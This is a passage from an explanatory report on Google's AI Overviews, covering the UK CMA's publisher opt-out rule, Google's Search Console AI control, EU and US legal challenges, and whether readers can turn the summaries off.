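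YouGov's 21% doesn't mean that the other 79% want an off switch, either. Some may have no opinion, and others might prefer a button that produces a summary on request, as Kagi has. A survey that offers only "on" and "off" would miss these people. A more useful survey would describe the Overview to a random sample of Google users and ask whether they want it "always", "when I ask" or "never".

Google's survey of schools is the hardest to interpret. An administrator who told Google that schools should have control over AI could easily have meant Search without the summaries. Google reports the answer as support for its policy, but Gonez or Mamdani could quote it against that policy. The petition is clearly worded, but people who feel strongly are more likely to sign petitions, so it can't show what most Google employees think.

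In Lee's playground story, pupils noticed the change within days, whereas hardly any adults in the browser experiment noticed that their Overviews were gone. Perhaps pupils relied on the summaries for schoolwork, or perhaps children talk more about their laptops than adults do. Lee also campaigns against the summaries and so had reason to notice who was discussing them. If pupils did notice within days, though, results from adults may underestimate how much children use Overviews.

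The evidence suggests that most people find the summaries fairly useful, don't feel strongly about them and wouldn't look for an off switch. That supports Google's decision to show them by default, but it has much less bearing on whether Google should offer a switch, because a switch wouldn't affect people who don't use it. If only 1% of the monthly users Google reports would turn Overviews off, that would be 25 million people.

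## What have regulators required, and does any rule give readers a choice?

Regulators in the UK and the European Union have focused on the websites whose pages are used in AI summaries, not on the people who see the summaries. Since December 3, 2026, UK rules have required Google to let websites keep their pages out of them. Those rules should give searchers clearer links to sources, but no way to opt out of the summaries.

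### How a website could leave before June 2026

Until June 2026, a website could keep its text out of AI Overviews only by giving up part or all of its ordinary search listing. Its owner could add an instruction called `nosnippet` to a page's code to keep the page out of Overviews. As Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google’s AI Search Features Means Now* explains, this also removed the short extract under the page's ordinary link. The veterinary site with the article on kneading cats would have appeared with only a title, while its rivals kept their extracts. A stronger instruction, `noindex`, removed the page from Google Search entirely.

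Google also had a control called Google-Extended, which let sites opt out of having their pages used to train Gemini models or to answer questions in the Gemini app. It had no effect on whether pages appeared in Overviews, because Google treated Overviews as part of Search even though a Gemini model writes them.

In January 2026, Google said in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was "exploring updates" that would let sites opt out of the AI features specifically. The same day, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a consultation on requiring such an opt-out.

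### What the UK requires

The CMA could act quickly because of a 2024 law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. The act lets the CMA designate a powerful company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity and then set rules for how the company behaves, without first proving that it has broken competition law. The CMA designated Google for general search in October 2025.

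Each rule must be proportionate and belong to one of the types listed in the Act. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated June 3, 2026, relies on three of these types. Two concern giving publishers information and presenting their options fairly. The third covers bundling and lets the CMA stop Google from "requiring or incentivising publishers" to use its generative AI alongside its traditional search engine.

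The rule covers websites anywhere, but only for answers that Google shows to people in the UK. The CMA chose this scope partly so that a British site that opted out wouldn't lose traffic to foreign rivals that couldn't opt out. Most of the rule took effect on December 3, and it runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes it.

The BBC, the Guardian's owner and many others had asked for more than a switch, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which explains the decision. They wanted Google to use separate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, for search and for AI, so that a site could block one and admit the other. The CMA thought this would work about as well as a switch but judged the switch more proportionate.

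Publishers also asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google replied that Search was an integrated product and "not merely a collection of separable features", an argument similar to one it made to American schools later that year. The CMA chose a single control for both, mainly because more controls could make the choice too complicated for websites.

Google also resisted controls for individual pages, arguing that they would force it to crawl the web constantly. The CMA saw no evidence for this, and Google later confirmed that it could build the controls in nine months. This is a reason not to treat Google's initial claims about what Search can do as final, though it doesn't prove that an off switch for readers would be just as feasible.

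### How Google's control compares with the rule

Google announced its Search Console switch on the same day as the CMA's decision. It tested the switch with some British sites first and began acting on their choices on June 17. Some American site owners could see it by July. *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that all sites worldwide had it by September 1.

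Sites are included unless their owners opt out. According to *Search generative AI control*, Google's help page for the switch, an excluded site's pages usually disappear within a few days from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's news feed. Owners can also set a different choice for one section of a site, such as recipes or news.

| What the UK requires | What Google offered in early December 2026 |
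| --- | --- |
| A way to keep content out of AI answers in Search | The switch in Search Console, worldwide |
| The same choice for a section of a site | Yes, if the owner registers the section separately |
| The same choice for a single page | Not due until March 2027 |
| A way to refuse AI training | Google-Extended, a separate control |
| A way to keep content out of the Gemini app's answers | Google-Extended |
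| Figures on how people respond to the content in AI features | Appearances since June for some sites, and clicks since December 1 |
| No penalty in ordinary results for leaving | Google says it doesn't use the choice to rank pages |
| Clear and accurate attribution | Links in the summaries, though their quality varies |

A site owner who wants to keep their content out of Google's AI entirely therefore has to use two controls. Even then, Google doesn't have to remove anything its models have already learned from the site. It may still get the content from open-source datasets, because the CMA decided not to restrict material that anyone can use. Several publishers had warned that this could let Google ignore their choice.

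Google did not want to give sites separate controls over training and grounding outside Search. It argued that a publisher could then accept the traffic from AI answers while refusing the training that makes the answers possible, and called this "free-riding". The CMA didn't require separate controls. Publishers could also accuse Google of free-riding, since it uses their reporting to write answers that keep readers from visiting their sites.

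The last two rows of the table are the hardest to check. A site that drops in the rankings after opting out can't easily tell whether Google penalized it, changed its formula or found a better page. A second UK rule, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), may help. It requires Google to rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and to be open about how it does so.

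Compliance with the attribution rule is hard to judge because the rule requires only "reasonable steps" and lets Google consider design and the user's experience. In the study of health questions described earlier, about a fifth of the statements in Overviews were factual claims without a citation. It isn't clear whether the CMA would consider that a breach. Google has to report on its compliance every six months in the first year, so the CMA will have chances to ask about uncited claims.

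### Why a website might stay in

The veterinary site can now opt out of AI Overviews and keep its ordinary search listing, but that may not bring its readers back. Google warns on its help page that content from other sites will still appear and "may appear similar to yours". Someone who asks why cats knead blankets will get the same kind of answer, with a competing site named as the source.

The click figures from Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment, 0.37 per search with an Overview and 0.62 without, show the problem. If the veterinary site leaves alone, the Overview stays, so organic clicks stay near 0.37 and the site loses any visits its citation brought. But if so many sites left that Google couldn't write a summary, clicks would return to about 0.62:

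0.62 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 1.68

That is about two-thirds more clicks for the sites to share. But a single site might do even better by staying in while its rivals left, since it would get all the citations. Each site could therefore decide to stay, even if they would all be better off leaving together.

The CMA anticipated part of this when it gave every site the same option to opt out, but a site's rivals may not use it. Many sites have no reason to. Wikipedia doesn't sell advertising, and a company that sells cat beds may be glad to have an Overview recommend them. Google's model can also write some answers without any sources, so even if many sites opted out, readers might get summaries based on worse pages instead of no summaries.

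Agarwal and Sen make a similar argument in an article on what their experiment means for policy, but they overstate it when they write that a publisher, whether it opts in or out, is unlikely to get any traffic when an Overview is present. People in their experiment still clicked ordinary results below the summaries, just less often. Their doubt that an opt-out can restore the lost clicks is better supported, since the summary that causes the loss is still there.

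The best real example of leaving AI features is the single site Southern describes. By the site's own estimate, those features had supplied 21% of its clicks. Clicks on its regular listings may have risen after it left. If they did, a site that leaves on its own may lose less than 21% of its clicks, because some people who would have clicked the citation click the ordinary link instead. But the site's traffic could also have changed for other reasons.

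News sites have another reason to hesitate before opting out. NewzDash, which sells publishers data on their visibility in search, found that Google sometimes puts its Top Stories box inside an Overview. This happened in 15.5% of the American trending-news results that had the box, and 17.5% of the British ones. Its founder, John Shehata, thinks a publisher that opts out will probably disappear from those boxes too, though Google hadn't confirmed this when Search Engine Journal covered the question. NewzDash also hadn't published its sample size, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

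### Can the threat of leaving help publishers?

The CMA doesn't expect every publisher to leave. It hopes the option will help publishers negotiate, because Google would have to offer enough traffic or money to keep them. This could work for a newspaper with exclusive reporting, but it is much less likely to work for the veterinary site, since hundreds of other pages explain why cats knead.

Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, two competition researchers, told the CMA that an opt-out would be ineffective and that the regulator should make Google pay for licenses instead. They pointed to an EU copyright law that gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their content or charge for it. In their view, Google's stronger bargaining position undermined that right. Davies is a former Google software engineer.

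Payment has drawbacks too. Agarwal and Sen point out that it can replace lost advertising income but not the subscribers a publisher might have gained from visitors, and that large publishers would probably get better deals than small ones. They also suggest making the links in summaries much more prominent, which would help sites of every size if people clicked the links. The CMA has acknowledged the publishers' worries and says it will bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if the switch doesn't do enough.

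### What the new click figures can tell a site

Publishers had good reason to wait before deciding whether to use Google's AI opt-out, because from June Google told some sites how often their pages appeared in AI features but not how often anyone clicked. Abu-Fadel reports in *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (2026) that the Daily Mail was among the publishers that wanted the click figures first.

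Google began releasing data on clicks from its AI features on December 1, two days before the British deadline. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that sites everywhere can now see their clicks and click-through rates (clicks divided by appearances) from these features, along with the general topics people searched for. Google won't show individual searches, for privacy reasons, because many are unique.

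The figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a site can't tell which one sent a visitor. Publishers had asked for separate figures, but Google argued that people increasingly move between the two. According to the CMA's short summary of the rule, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must also provide referral data. This would let a site identify visitors who came from an AI feature and check for itself whether they stayed, subscribed or bought anything.

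In the December announcement, Google argued that its AI features help websites, saying they send "billions of clicks to the web every week". At an estimated 5 trillion searches a year, Google handles about 96 billion a week, so even 5 billion clicks would be roughly one for every 19 searches. Google also says that half of the sites that appear in AI features every day get a higher click-through rate there than from Search overall, which implies that the other half don't.

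A publisher can't tell from the totals or the rates what would happen if its site opted out. Without the citation, a person who clicked it might have clicked the site's ordinary link instead, or might have read the summary and gone away. The page-level control due in March could help, because a publisher could then exclude a random half of its articles and compare the two halves. That comparison still wouldn't show what would happen if its rivals opted out too.

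### The European Commission's investigation

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks EU competition law. This route is slower than the British one because the Commission must establish that Google abused its market power before penalizing the company. The possible penalty is also much larger, at up to 10% of Google's global annual revenue.

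The Commission has been trying to find out whether the new switch solves the problem. In July 2026 it sent publishers a questionnaire, due by August 28. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission asked whether they planned to opt out, what would persuade them to, and what they thought of Google's decision in May to join AI Overviews to AI Mode. These questions are sensible because an opt-out that almost no publisher can realistically use is not much of a remedy. But low use alone wouldn't prove that publishers felt unable to opt out, because some of them may like being cited.

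France has become important to the investigation. Google introduced Overviews there only on July 22, 2026. In October, five French publishers' groups sent the Commission evidence from that launch, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026). The late launch could also make France useful to researchers, since French sites have recent traffic records from before and after the summaries appeared.

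In August, a French press association also asked the country's competition authority to make Google pay for the material in Overviews, according to Stanciuc (2026), *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*. The Commission's own case was still open at the end of October, when the five groups added their evidence.

This case is separate from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026), which found that Google favors its own services in search rankings, including shopping comparisons and flight bookings. That decision applies a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest technology companies.

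### American lawsuits and the tying argument

In the United States, the homework-help company Chegg sued Google in February 2025, and Penske Media, the publisher of Rolling Stone, sued that September. Both argue that Google uses its power over search to get material for its AI summaries. They say a publisher that wants visitors from Google has to let Google collect its pages, which Google then uses to write answers that keep visitors away.

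This is close to a claim of tying, where a company with power over one product makes customers take a second to get the first. In these cases the publisher supplies something instead of buying it, so lawyers also use the term "reciprocal dealing" for the claim that Google sends search traffic only to sites that also supply its AI.

Much depends on whether search and summaries are separate. Google can argue that an Overview is just part of Search, as it has told both the CMA and American schools. The publishers can answer that Google leaves Overviews off about half of ordinary searches and now offers websites a switch to leave the summaries and stay in Search. The switch also helps Google, though, because it weakens publishers' claim that Google forces them to accept both. It doesn't affect complaints about the two years before the switch existed.

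The browser experiment supports the publishers' claim that summaries reduce visits to their sites, but Agarwal and Sen say it doesn't establish an antitrust violation. The experiment didn't define a market or examine whether Google had shut out competitors. They think the results could also matter in copyright cases, where courts consider whether a new use of a work replaces the original.

In the US government's case against Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta declined in September 2025 to order an opt-out for publishers. American websites still got an opt-out less than a year later, because Google extended worldwide a control that British regulators were about to require.

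### What readers get from these rules

Readers in the UK get some benefit from the publisher rule, which requires Google to attribute content clearly and provide a clear way to open the source. This makes summaries easier to check, although hardly anyone opens the sources now.

The CMA's draft guidance had mentioned factuality metrics, which are figures on how accurate the summaries are. Google objected that these would reveal sensitive information to competitors, and the CMA removed them. It reasoned that nobody could fairly compare Google with rivals that published no such figures, and it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than similar services. Google now has to explain only the steps it takes to ensure and measure accuracy, which is less useful to readers. The concern about competition is reasonable, but removing the metrics leaves readers dependent on outside tests that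 disagree with one another.

The CMA's other proposal, a "user choice" rule, would help people choose a search engine on Android phones and in Google's Chrome browser, but it wouldn't give them a switch to turn off AI summaries. The CMA (2026) updated its plans for the rule in September. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) describes a screen with up to 12 options that people using Chrome on computers and iPhones couldn't skip. By late October the consultation had closed, and the CMA said it was analyzing the responses (*Google's general search services*, 2026).

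Such a screen could lead someone to a search engine that has a switch for summaries, but it wouldn't give them Google without the summaries. Since AI assistants could also appear on it, some people might end up with more generated answers. The screen may also change little, since most people in the American experiment on default search engines stayed with Google when they had to choose. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) criticized the earlier version of the package for not addressing the causes of Google's market power.

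Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires a label on some AI-written text about matters of public interest if no person has reviewed it. Both duties are planned to start in August 2026. How far they apply to search summaries is debatable, but Google already prints "AI Overview" above its summaries, so the duties may not change what people see. California's AI Transparency Act, also from 2024, covers AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text.

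Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may come closest to giving readers a right to choose. Article 38 requires very large search engines to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on a profile of the user. An Overview doesn't need a profile, so this requirement doesn't remove it. But it shows that lawmakers can require a search engine to offer a different version of its results.

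### Why publishers came first

Competition law could help publishers more easily than readers. Publishers supply something Google needs, can show falling traffic and lost income, and have trade groups with lawyers. A reader annoyed by an Overview pays nothing for Search, loses perhaps a few seconds, and can select the Web filter or try another search engine. In the browser experiment, people were about equally satisfied with and without the summaries, which gives a regulator little evidence of measurable harm to the average user.

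Regulators also expect readers to benefit indirectly. The CMA argues that there will be more good material to read if publishers can earn a living. This is plausible, but better sources would not help readers who simply want to remove the summary.

The law may be less of an obstacle to a rule for readers than these priorities suggest. The CMA based the publisher rule partly on its power to stop Google from making publishers use its AI alongside ordinary search. A person who wants links and gets an Overview could make nearly the same complaint, and the Act doesn't seem to reserve that power for publishers. The CMA would still have to show that a rule for readers was proportionate, and Google would point to the Web filter.

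A school district that wants Search without the AI might have the strongest case. Its complaint is much closer to ordinary tying than the publishers' claims are, because the district is the customer. The weak points are that Google doesn't charge for Search and a district can easily change search engines.
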